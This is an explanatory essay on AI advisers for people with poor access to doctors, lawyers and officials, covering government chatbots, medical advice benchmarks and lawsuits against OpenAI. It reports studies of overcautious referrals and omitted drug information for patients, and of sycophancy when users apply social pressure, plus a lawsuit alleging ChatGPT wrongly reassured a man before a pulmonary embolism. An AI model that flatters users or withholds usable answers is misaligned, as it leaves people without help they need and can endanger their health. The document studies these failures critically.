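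Ama Krushi started in 2018 as a phone service that gave farmers advice through automated voice calls, and added AI later. The trial therefore mainly supports cheap advice by phone, whether or not AI produces it. Services like this can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer per year, compared with $30 to $35 for advice in person. If the reported benefit-cost ratios apply to that cost, the average farmer gains between about $1.35 and $2.25 a year. That is an excellent return for a government, and the service had more than 7 million users by 2025, but gains this small won't lift many families out of poverty.

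Generative AI could improve on recorded messages by answering a farmer's own question or examining a photograph of a diseased leaf. But the World Bank warns that advice suited to Kenya's Rift Valley could do harm on the plains of Bihar in India, and that a wrong pesticide dose could ruin a crop or poison someone. A farmer may not realise the advice was wrong until harvest, and may then blame the weather. A family that eats what it grows could go hungry before anyone works out whose mistake it was.

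### Whether the state has to honour a wrong answer

While New York was defending its chatbot in 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, mentioned a case in which an airline's chatbot had misled a customer. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Kim meant that the city couldn't risk losing people's trust, but his remark also described the law more accurately than he may have intended.

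Lynch's *AI no substitute for robust and inclusive public services* recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a man booked a flight to his grandmother's funeral after the airline's chatbot led him to believe he could claim a partial refund. The chatbot didn't mention that he couldn't claim after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the company responsible for everything on its website.

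People who rely on a government's mistake often have less protection. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Richmond, a former civilian employee of the Navy, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. He asked Navy staff about the limit, and they gave him wrong information orally and in writing. He relied on it, earned too much and lost six months of benefits.

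The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he wasn't entitled to the money. Under the Constitution, only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury, so an employee's bad advice can't oblige the government to pay a benefit that the law doesn't allow. A claimant misled by a federal chatbot is unlikely to win either, since written advice from a human official wasn't enough. The ruling concerned federal benefits, so it doesn't settle whether a New York shopkeeper could use MyCity's advice as a defence against a fine.

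English law gave K more protection. In February 2023 the High Court held that officials' repeated assurances had created a legitimate expectation, a legal principle that can hold public bodies to their promises, even though the officials had misunderstood the law. The department could lawfully keep its promise because it could choose whether to recover an overpayment, whereas the American agency had no legal power to pay Richmond.

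K's victory may not help many other people. The defence fails if the claimant left out or misstated a relevant fact, according to the British charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). In 2025 the Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* confirmed that ordinary benefits tribunals can rule on the size of such a debt but can't cancel it on the ground that the department caused it. A claimant must therefore either persuade the department to waive the debt or go to the High Court. In the year to spring 2021, the department recorded 337,000 Universal Credit overpayments caused by its own errors and waived about 10 of them, according to Public Law Project.

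None of these government cases involved a chatbot, but someone misled by one would probably have a weaker claim than K. She had explained her full circumstances to the officials handling her case, while chatbot users often leave out relevant facts. The department could also argue that it had promised nothing, because the chatbot carried a notice that its answers might contain errors.

The airline passenger won in Canada, but Canadian taxpayers who rely on wrong advice from the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) still owe the tax. Mondaq's *Taxpayer reassessed for acting on information given to him by the CRA* describes a man who followed the agency's advice. The Tax Court couldn't reduce his tax bill, because the advice was wrong about what the law required. The agency can waive penalties and interest when its own public information was wrong.

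### The case for government chatbots

The best argument for government chatbots is that officials also get the rules wrong, and a chatbot could help people notice. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) has unusually good evidence of such mistakes. Auditors called the CRA 167 times between February and May 2025 with general tax and benefit questions. They also checked a sample of the agency's recorded calls from the public.

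| Share of officials' answers that were accurate | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' calls, general questions | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The auditors also asked the CRA's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, but the result makes it plausible that a general chatbot could correct some of the officials' mistakes. The CRA has since moved Charlie to generative AI and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*.

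Officials did much better on individual taxes when callers asked about their own accounts, partly because many of those questions were about using the agency's website. Charlie can't answer such questions. The officials' poor record on general questions may be due to how their performance was scored. Accuracy and completeness counted for only 9% of the score, while keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly counted for 45%. Giving accuracy and completeness more weight might improve the answers without AI.

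Knowing that an official is wrong helps only if someone can overrule the official. The published guidance supported K, but she still needed a judge. A correct answer from a chatbot might persuade an official who has made an honest mistake, but is less likely to persuade one who has been told to refuse.

Chatbots are also available when offices are closed. Callers who chose to speak to a CRA official in the 2024–25 financial year waited 31 minutes on average, and only 18% got through within 15 minutes. For someone who only needs to know a deadline, an instant answer at midnight is clearly better than waiting.

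A government could use automation as a reason to make its staff harder to reach. The CRA's phone system diverted about 8.6 million calls to recorded self-service options that year without offering the caller a person, up from 1.4 million the year before. Meanwhile, the number of staff answering calls fell from 5,837 to 4,547. The diverted calls went to a phone menu rather than to the chatbot Charlie, but a chatbot could serve the same purpose. A caller with a question about their own account could then reach the chatbot at any hour but wouldn't get help from it.

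The argument that chatbots could reduce corruption because they don't take bribes has the least evidence behind it. No study appears to have measured whether introducing a chatbot reduces bribery. It could plausibly help where officials overcharge people who don't know the official fee. In Annan's experiment in Ghana, learning the official prices helped mobile money customers. But the agents there were selling a service that customers could buy elsewhere, and they could lose their licences. A clerk who is the only person able to stamp a land title can demand money even from someone who knows the stamp is free.

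Software can do more about this kind of bribery if it takes over part of the clerk's decision. Kenya's courts now use an algorithm to suggest a mediator for each case, based on mediators' accreditation, availability and past results. Court staff used to arrange this by phone, which could take up to 10 days, and most cases now get a mediator within one day. Clifford Ogutu, a court assistant, told the World Bank that assignments had become fairer and more transparent. This is one employee's impression, not a measure of corruption, but automating part of the decision is more promising than offering a chatbot that explains the rules when people still have to deal with the same clerk.

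## How an AI that serves its user can still cause harm

An AI adviser can do harm without the motives of a clerk who wants a bribe or a lender that profits from late fees. Suppose a chatbot has no sponsor, and its developers have succeeded in training it to put each user's interests first. It still wouldn't know what the local shop has in stock, and nobody would be there to notice its mistakes.

### Referrals to a doctor who isn't there

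When a chatbot tells someone to see a professional, it leaves the hardest part of the case to a person who can examine them. If the user can't reach such a person, they get a referral they can't use and no answer. The chatbot may also omit details that it would normally be right to leave to a doctor.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' mental health advice changes with who is asking. The study gave 41 models 19 written cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing their own symptoms. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, and in 66% of answers to clinicians. Another model counted these recommendations, and human coders who checked a sample found somewhat fewer, so the true figures may be lower.

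Patients also learned less from the answers. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model suggested the drug in 92% of its answers to clinicians and 18% of its answers to patients. The patient figure rose to 79% when patients asked specifically about medication. Leaving the drug out does little harm if a doctor will bring it up at the next appointment, but a patient without a doctor may never hear of it. That patient would still need someone to prescribe it.

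Explicit disclaimers, in which a chatbot states that it isn't a doctor, have followed a different path from referrals. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released over four years. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell steadily:

- 26.3% for the one model from 2022
- 12.4% for models from 2023
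- 7.5% for models from 2024
- 0.97% for models from 2025

Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so nearly all the answers they studied could still have included that advice. In the 2026 audit, 14% of the answers to patients and relatives contained a disclaimer. The audit covered only mental health, where disclaimers have usually been more common, so it doesn't show that they are coming back. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%.

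Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer. Disclaimers might help someone who is choosing between a chatbot and a doctor, but a person who has only the chatbot needs to know which part of the answer is doubtful and what signs of danger to watch for.

The same referral can be useful to one person and useless to another. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who had used chatbots for mental health support, found that reactions to referrals depended on access and circumstance. Some people who could get care decided later that the chatbot had been right to send them to it. One user felt "infantilized" because he already knew that he could see a doctor.

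Few tests examine what models do when users explain that they can't get care. HealthBench, OpenAI's large test of health advice, includes some conversations with such users. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a person with scalp psoriasis keeps getting advice to see a doctor, then reveals that they can't afford to go back to the clinic. In another, a person with sickle cell anaemia asks which painkiller to buy because they can't see a doctor right away. A Japanese model, LLM-jp-3.1, suggested two common painkillers and recommended contacting a clinic if they didn't work. It lost marks because it gave no doses and didn't list danger signs such as chest pain and fever, which someone without a doctor needs to know.

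The closest large test, in Ariel and Laban's *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), covers many kinds of obstacles. They wrote 130 requests, each containing a fact that rules out the obvious answer, such as an eligibility cut-off that the user doesn't meet. They then judged whether each reply would still contain a useful answer without its comforting sentences. Six of the seven leading models failed in less than 1% of cases. Three small, freely downloadable models failed in 23.6%.

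All three small models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the gap matters for poor countries, where a charity or ministry may choose a small model because it is cheap to run. Kenya's PROMPTS service for pregnant women, for example, runs on technology based on a family of freely downloadable models. The test measured only whether a reply contained substance, so a confident wrong answer would have passed.

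AI models now rarely refuse health questions outright. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Eighteen models refused none, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication or requests from clinicians. Only empty replies counted as refusals, so the counts exclude answers that were polite but unhelpful.

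### Answers that match what the user hopes

A parent who lives a day's travel from a doctor has a strong reason to hope that a child's fever will pass, and might ask a chatbot, "It's probably just a cold, isn't it?" A sycophantic chatbot would agree. This kind of agreement is most dangerous for people with the worst access to care, because they have the most reason to want reassurance and nobody else to tell them if the chatbot is wrong.

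Ariel and Laban measured sycophancy in a smaller experiment with eight models and 320 answers. They wrote simple and complex requests, each with and without social pressure on the model. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it flattered the user, accepted the user's view of the situation without question, or approved of the user's conduct.

| Type of request | Sycophantic answers without pressure | Sycophantic answers with pressure |
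|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0% | 66% |
| Complex | 35% | 84% |

These numbers are not rates of bad advice, because a chatbot can praise a plan and then explain why it won't work. Two people who checked the 80 answers to complex requests without pressure also found 28 sycophantic, but 25 of those still contained useful help. The raters disagreed fairly often about what counted as flattery, and a language model graded the other answers.

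The experiment is better evidence that social pressure changes how models respond. That could be dangerous in triage, where a small change in advice may decide whether a family travels for care. ChatGPT Health changed its advice in borderline cases more often when friends or family had played down the symptoms, though not always towards less urgent care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compared models' triage advice with doctors' judgements, also found that medically irrelevant details of wording could change a recommendation.

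When a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who has a doctor, they may find out at their next visit. A user who has no doctor can only ask the chatbot again, and will probably phrase the question in the same hopeful way.

### Advice made for somewhere else

A chatbot learns mostly from text about places with many writers and internet users. If a user doesn't mention where they are, it may recommend a drug that local shops don't sell, apply another country's law or suggest a helpline that the user can't call. Advice that is correct elsewhere can therefore fail this user.

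HealthBench tests for this. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to develop the test's 5,000 conversations. Each conversation is graded on criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. A model's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn, so 0.4 means 40% of the available points, not 40% of answers correct. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the two of the test's seven themes that matter most here. "Context seeking" covers whether a model asks for important details that are missing, and "global health" covers whether it adapts its advice to local diseases, customs and resources.

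Hisada and colleagues list the scores by theme for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and compare them with its scores on a Japanese translation.

| Theme | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 0.661 | 0.637 |
| All conversations | 0.479 | 0.446 |
| Global health | 0.398 | 0.338 |
| Context seeking | 0.377 | 0.329 |

GPT-4.1 was much better at recognising emergencies than at asking for missing facts or adapting its advice to the user's location, and its scores on those two weaker skills also fell the most after translation. Part of the drop may come from the test itself. GPT-4.1 advised a Japanese user with diabetes to eat tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) for protein, which is sensible in Japan, but it lost marks because the criteria called for foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

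This problem is widespread. Hisada and colleagues had another model rate whether the test's content suited Japan. It rated 82% of the conversations as suitable without changes, but only 39% of the scoring criteria. Japanese doctors didn't check these ratings, so the percentages are rough. One of the clearest mismatches concerns the psoriasis patient who couldn't afford the clinic. The criteria reward a model for explaining how long the patient can use clobetasol, a strong steroid, without supervision, but clobetasol requires a prescription in Japan. A model could therefore score well by giving a poor Japanese patient advice they couldn't follow.

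*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a critique by Kenyan researchers, who found that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western clinical practice. They proposed basing scores on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines, but haven't tested any models that way. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), which examines HealthBench's treatment of sexual and reproductive health, warns that tests built for one culture can give low scores to answers that are accurate and useful in another.

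Newer models score higher on HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.16, while *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Claude Opus 5, after deducting points for long answers and without letting the models reason at length first. The scoring methods differ, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The overall scores also don't show whether the models have improved at asking questions or adapting to local conditions.

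HealthBench is becoming less informative. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reviews medical AI tests, dropped HealthBench because the current models it tried had scores that were too similar. The project kept four of the 388 tests it considered and added one of its own, but none of the five mainly concerns advice to patients or the public. This leaves a gap in testing for the use that matters most where doctors are scarce.

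There is even less evidence for African languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) translated 30 HealthBench conversations into five languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili and 0.44 in English, but medical experts graded the Swahili answers and a language model graded the English ones, so the scores are weak evidence of which language the model handles better.

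Some of the facts that matter most are not in any training text. In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), a participant from Ecuador said that a pharmacy might have no medicine because criminals had extorted it or stolen its supplies. In Lima, neighbours used WhatsApp to warn each other about criminals posing as health workers. A chatbot without this information could recommend visiting the pharmacy or waiting for a health worker, which is good advice in general but may not be in these places.

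Providers may not notice such failures. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) reports on interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of AI in law, education and journalism. People in poorer countries tended to use AI for more ambitious tasks, sometimes in place of a lawyer or teacher. None of the AI companies that Popken and Raman spoke to reported having evaluated harms in many countries at once.

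### Harm to people outside the conversation

Loyalty to its user gives an AI adviser no reason to protect anyone else. Suppose 1,000 parents each ask a chatbot about a child with a cough, and an antibiotic would help 20 of the children. A parent may reasonably think that a 2% chance of helping the child is worth a dollar for the pills and some risk of an upset stomach. If the chatbot recommends the antibiotic to all of them, 980 children take it needlessly. This gives resistant bacteria an advantage, and other families' children may later catch infections that are harder to treat.

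Doctors prescribe needless antibiotics too, but guidelines, prescribing rules and colleagues limit this somewhat. Where shops sell antibiotics without a prescription, the chatbot's advice may be the last check before the parent buys them. But AI doesn't have to increase antibiotic use. In the Penda trial in Kenya, spending on antibiotics was lower when clinical officers had the AI tool, though a clinician made the final decision.

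Legal disputes show the problem more directly because someone is on the other side. Suppose two families in a village both claim a strip of farmland. One family has a phone and tells a chatbot that they have farmed the strip for 20 years, but not that they paid the other family rent for the first ten. The chatbot writes a persuasive letter to the village chief. In a court case, the other family's lawyer would ask about the rent. If the other family has neither a lawyer nor a phone, the chief may see only that letter, and a more capable model would make it more persuasive.

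Lawyers also write one-sided letters, and a good legal system allows for this by relying on an opponent to answer and a judge to decide. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lawyer has obligations to the legal system as well as to the client, and must act so that these don't conflict. A chatbot serving only its user would have an obligation to the client but none to the legal system. Sycophancy makes this worse, because a chatbot that accepts the user's account of a quarrel also takes a side against someone it hasn't heard from.

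No study appears to have measured how often advice that helps an AI's user harms somebody else. The closest evidence is the growth in paperwork that Shah and Levy found in US federal cases brought without lawyers. Some of that growth may come from good claims that people couldn't previously afford to bring, but other people also have to spend time on the weak ones, and the chatbot's user doesn't compensate them for it.

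### The same mistake for everyone

A hundred practitioners make different mistakes, but a single AI adviser can make the same mistake for every user who asks the same question. Suppose 10,000 people in each of two regions have a certain illness, and each adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong about how to treat it. In one region, 100 practitioners each see 100 patients, and their errors are independent. In the other, all 10,000 patients ask the same AI.

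| Outcome | 100 practitioners | One AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of patients who get wrong advice | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that nobody gets wrong advice | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 1,000 patients do | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 10,000 do | Practically zero | 5% |

On average, 500 of the 10,000 people in each region get wrong advice. About five of the 100 practitioners are wrong, so the total in their region is rarely far from 500. The AI has a 5% chance of giving everyone wrong advice, and otherwise gives it to no one. The AI region is therefore usually better off, but it risks a disaster that the practitioners would almost never cause together.

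Real cases fall between these extremes. Practitioners make the same errors when their textbooks or guidelines are wrong. An AI's errors can also differ from user to user, as when a chatbot in the Oxford-led trial gave opposite advice to two people who described the same brain haemorrhage in similar words. Errors caused by a gap in the model's knowledge are more likely to affect everyone than errors caused by a user's choice of words.

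Using several chatbots protects people only if the chatbots make different mistakes. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, all 41 models recommended cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety, and it appeared in 92.5% of the relevant answers. For the typical condition, the most popular talking therapy appeared in 84% of answers. The models also tended to rate their most frequent recommendations highly, so most of this agreement is probably on good advice. But it suggests a second chatbot's opinion is less independent than it seems.

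A provider can also introduce a new error for every user in a single update. Flathers and colleagues found that the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI each scored slightly lower than their immediate predecessors in tests of mental health conversations. The largest drop was from 0.627 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.568 for Kimi K3. A model can therefore get worse for people with a particular problem while improving in general. In the larger audit, the researchers could pin only five of the 41 models to a dated version. They identified the rest by names or version numbers, and developers could update some of those models without notice.

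When an AI repeats an error, its provider can correct it for everyone at once, whereas five mistaken practitioners would each need retraining. But someone has to notice the error first, which is hard for individual users. Suppose 10,000 patients across 500 villages all get the same wrong advice, and it seriously harms one in 100. If those 100 cases are spread at random, about 410 villages would see none and only about nine would see more than one. Each family would probably blame bad luck, but someone who collected reports from all 500 villages would have 100 similar cases and could find the cause.

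### What training on law and professional norms could fix

Many of these failures might come from faulty training rather than from missing institutions. Good doctors don't flatter patients or hand out antibiotics to everyone who asks, and good lawyers don't make false claims. If developers can teach a model to answer medical questions, they may be able to teach it professional conduct too.

Kolt and colleagues survey the most developed version of this idea, which they call legal alignment. It has three parts:

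- Developers could train a system to follow the rules that would apply to a person doing the same job. A diagnostic system, for example, would meet the legal standard of care.
- A system could use legal methods of interpretation, such as reasoning from earlier cases, when its instructions are vague. Developers' written principles often contain phrases like "uphold fairness" with only a few examples.
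- Developers could borrow legal structures for relationships of trust. The law sometimes requires an agent to ask the person they work for to clarify an instruction, which is close to what HealthBench calls context seeking.

The idea is clearly attractive because legislatures and courts in democracies make rules more openly than AI companies do, and the law already limits in detail what one person may do for another at a third person's expense. There is also evidence that training can reduce failures of this general type. In tests by Ariel and Laban, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave empty comfort in 32.3% of cases where the user faced a real obstacle, and its successor GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2.3%.

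But training can only improve what the model does with the information it has.

| Failure | What better training could do | What would need someone outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Referring people to absent professionals | Ask what help the user can reach, and explain the safest step available | A person who can examine or treat the urgent cases |
| Telling users what they hope to hear | Reward honest answers over agreement | Testers who can confirm that the training worked |
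| Giving advice that doesn't fit the place | Ask where the user is and look up the current rules | Local people who report shortages, scams and unwritten practices |
| Harming people outside the conversation | Refuse to make false claims, and respect limits on drugs such as antibiotics | Someone who hears the other side and can decide |
| Repeating an error across many users | Make errors rarer | Someone who compares outcomes across users and can order a correction |

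Sycophancy is the most fixable of the five, because the model already has what it needs to give an honest answer. Training can only partly fix unhelpful referrals. A chatbot could explain how to give fluids and which signs mean the parent must travel to a clinic whatever the cost, but the clinic would still be just as far away.

Professional norms could make the referral problem worse. Doctors and lawyers wrote many of their rules assuming that colleagues would be available, so a model that copied those rules might refer even more often. A model that followed a law reserving legal advice for lawyers would have to turn away a tenant who has no lawyer. Norms can also support giving advice. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* explains that American doctors may not prescribe illegal drugs such as heroin but may advise patients on using them more safely,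 and recommends the same standard for chatbots. It argues that refusing all such questions drives people to less reliable sources.

An AI adviser that follows local law has to determine which place's law applies. Oregon allows therapeutic use of psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, but US federal law still bans it. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that the same dosing advice might support legal therapy in Portland and help someone commit a serious crime in Boise, in neighbouring Idaho. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the law where the system's user, its developer, its servers or the people affected by its actions are located. They suggest giving systems location data and regularly updated collections of local rules. That should work well for published laws, but it wouldn't have helped K, the British benefits claimant, with the government's unpublished policy on waiving debts.

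Harm to third parties is harder to prevent through training because the model lacks information that someone else has. A model could ask the family with the phone whether it has ever paid rent on the disputed land, and could refuse to write anything it knew to be false. But a family that wants the land may not answer truthfully, and the model cannot question the neighbours. Even if both families used the same honest chatbot, someone would still have to choose between their accounts.

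Repeated errors may be the strongest reason to have someone outside the model check its advice. If a model learned a rule incorrectly in training, it would repeat the error to every user, and that consistency would make the advice look more reliable. When a court misreads a law, it publishes its reasons and the losing party can appeal, whereas chatbot users each see only their own answer.

Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" that complements other approaches, and write that it can't replace regulation, particularly rules that make companies pay for harm. They also note that developers don't generally design current systems to comply with the law, and that most tests measure how well a model performs legal work rather than whether it obeys legal rules. The proposal is therefore a research agenda, and its effects on the five failures are still a matter of judgement.

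Institutions deter bad conduct, and they also discover and correct mistakes. A model that reliably followed professional norms would need less deterrence, so the claim that even an aligned AI fails without institutions is too strong if it covers every failure. But the model would need just as much help discovering its mistakes. If a patient got worse at home, that outcome would never appear in its training data unless someone recorded it.

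## Complaints, liability and oversight after harmful advice

When someone is harmed after following a chatbot's advice, they are often the only person who could report it. A complaint leads to a remedy, such as compensation or a correction, only if the person notices the harm, links it to the advice, has a record of what the chatbot wrote, finds a body with legal power over the case and gets it to act.

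Suppose a chatbot's advice harms 1,000 people. The chances in this invented example apply to people who have completed all the earlier steps.

| Step | Chance of success | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | 0.3 | 300 |
| Links it to the advice | 0.4 | 120 |
| Has a record | 0.5 | 60 |
| Finds a body with jurisdiction | 0.2 | 12 |
| Obtains a result | 0.25 | 3 |

Only three of the 1,000 get a remedy, although no single step is close to impossible. If the chance of finding a body with jurisdiction rose from 0.2 to 0.8, 48 people would find one and 12 would get a remedy. Saving every conversation would help less, raising the chance of having a record from 0.5 to 1 and the number of remedies to six.

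With so few remedies, the provider has little financial reason to prevent the harm. If each of the 1,000 injuries deserves $10,000 in compensation but only three are compensated, the provider pays $30,000 for $10 million of harm. A $1 million safety measure that prevented all the injuries would be well worth it for society, but it would be a poor investment for the provider unless the provider also feared bad publicity. Even if 12 injuries were compensated, the provider would pay only $120,000.

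The provider also learns little about what went wrong. Suppose ten separate faults in the model each harmed 100 people. There is a 72% chance that the three successful cases each involve a different fault, in which case they would look like unrelated accidents. With 12 cases, at least two must share a fault, so someone comparing them might notice a pattern.

### When a doctor uses AI and when a patient does

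A patient harmed by a doctor who relied on AI can make a claim against the doctor. US doctors have a legal duty to provide treatment that meets professional standards of skill and diligence. Doctors can feel that the responsibility is entirely theirs, as reflected in the title of *It's still 100% on me*, a 2026 study in which Mansi, Kim and colleagues interviewed 19 American physicians about an imagined tool that recommends drugs and doses.

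| | A doctor consults the AI | A patient consults it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the patient a duty of care | The doctor, and often the hospital | Unsettled |
| What standard applies | What a competent doctor would have done | No agreed standard for a chatbot |
| What evidence exists | Medical notes, professional guidelines and expert witnesses | The conversation, if the patient kept it, and the provider's internal records |
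| Who might pay | The doctor, an employer or an insurer | The provider, if a court finds it liable |
| Who could lose a licence | The doctor | Nobody |

A doctor's liability gives patients someone to pursue, but it can also discourage doctors from using good tools. The physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed said uncertainty about their legal position would lead them to avoid the tool's advice. They might feel differently about a real tool that their hospital had approved. At Penda Health in Kenya, the AI's advice was mostly sound, but clinical officers already acted on too little of it, and fear of blame could lead them to act on even less.

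When a patient consults a chatbot alone, the patient bears the loss unless a court decides that the provider owed them a duty.

### What the terms of use say

Providers' terms of use place much of the responsibility on the user. In the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and Anthropic told consumer users not to rely on output without independently confirming its accuracy. Someone with no professional to ask may be unable to follow either instruction.

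OpenAI's terms also barred people from using output about a person to make medical, legal, housing or other important decisions about that person. The rule seems aimed at employers, insurers and landlords, but read literally it would also cover a parent who asks ChatGPT whether a feverish child needs a doctor and acts on the answer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most the company would pay | $100, or what the user paid over the previous 12 months if that was more | $100, or what the user paid over the previous six months if that was more |
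| Where disputes go | Mostly private arbitration, with remaining cases in San Francisco courts | San Francisco courts |

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's general terms, a free user could recover at most $100, and a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. None of these amounts would cover one night in most American hospitals. European users have somewhat different terms.

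Courts don't always enforce such limits. California law, for example, voids contract terms that excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Still, a user who reads that they can win at most $100 may never call a lawyer. OpenAI's terms also barred class actions, which are often the only affordable way to pursue many small claims.

### Lawsuits over advice in the United States

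Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, has gone further than most people who blame a chatbot for an injury by suing OpenAI. He filed the case in a San Francisco court in July 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). Winters alleges that he asked ChatGPT about recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, and that it advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. He says that when he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was probably not dangerous.

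The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which nearly killed him. According to the lawsuit, doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to consult a professional but later stopped, and that after his hospital stay it urged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended.

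If these allegations are true, Winters had unusually good evidence. His injury was sudden and severe, doctors connected it to something the chatbot had advised, and the chat history included that advice. He also found lawyers who specialise in suing technology companies. A parent whose child recovers slowly from an untreated infection would have much less evidence to show a court.

Winters argues that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He wants damages and an order requiring ChatGPT to end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. He also wants OpenAI to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited its safety. Ending the conversation could harm someone far from a hospital, who may need instructions during the journey.

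OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. That is hard to reconcile with its January 2026 document on health care, which presented messages from American "hospital deserts" as evidence of the chatbot's value. The company also said that blaming chatbots for people's medical outcomes oversimplifies the problem. It has a point in this case, because Winters had doctors and test results as well as a chatbot, and a court will have to decide how much each influenced him.

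The lawsuit shows that courts act more slowly than software changes. GPT-4o, the model Winters used, left service in February 2026, five months before he sued. A court can still award him damages, but it is too late for a ruling to protect anyone from that model.

#### The eight state lawsuits

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, can act without waiting for each injured person to come forward. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

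The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled people about how safe and reliable ChatGPT was. Most of the attention has gone to children, suicide and violence, but the complaints also cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They describe sycophancy as a way to keep people engaged and dependent on the product. The states are seeking court orders to change how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

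A state that sues over misleading safety claims can avoid several of the obstacles an individual faces. It can collect examples from many users, and it never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use. Its case doesn't depend entirely on proving that a particular answer caused a particular injury. But even if a state wins, a person who followed bad medical advice may receive nothing, because civil penalties normally go to the government.

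OpenAI's reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), focuses on young users. The company said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. The protections include parental controls and break reminders, which would do little for an adult asking about chest pain.

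OpenAI may also argue that it has already fixed much of what the states describe. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

Similar lawsuits forced Meta to agree in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, settling claims by nearly every state. Forty-two attorneys general had begun that litigation in 2023, so it took about three years even with far more states involved.

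The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the FTC had subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and these seem to concern rogue AI agents at least as much as bad advice. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is also about security, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

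The United States therefore has courts, specialist lawyers and several government bodies that can demand a provider's records, but none of these cases over advice has yet produced a judgment against OpenAI.

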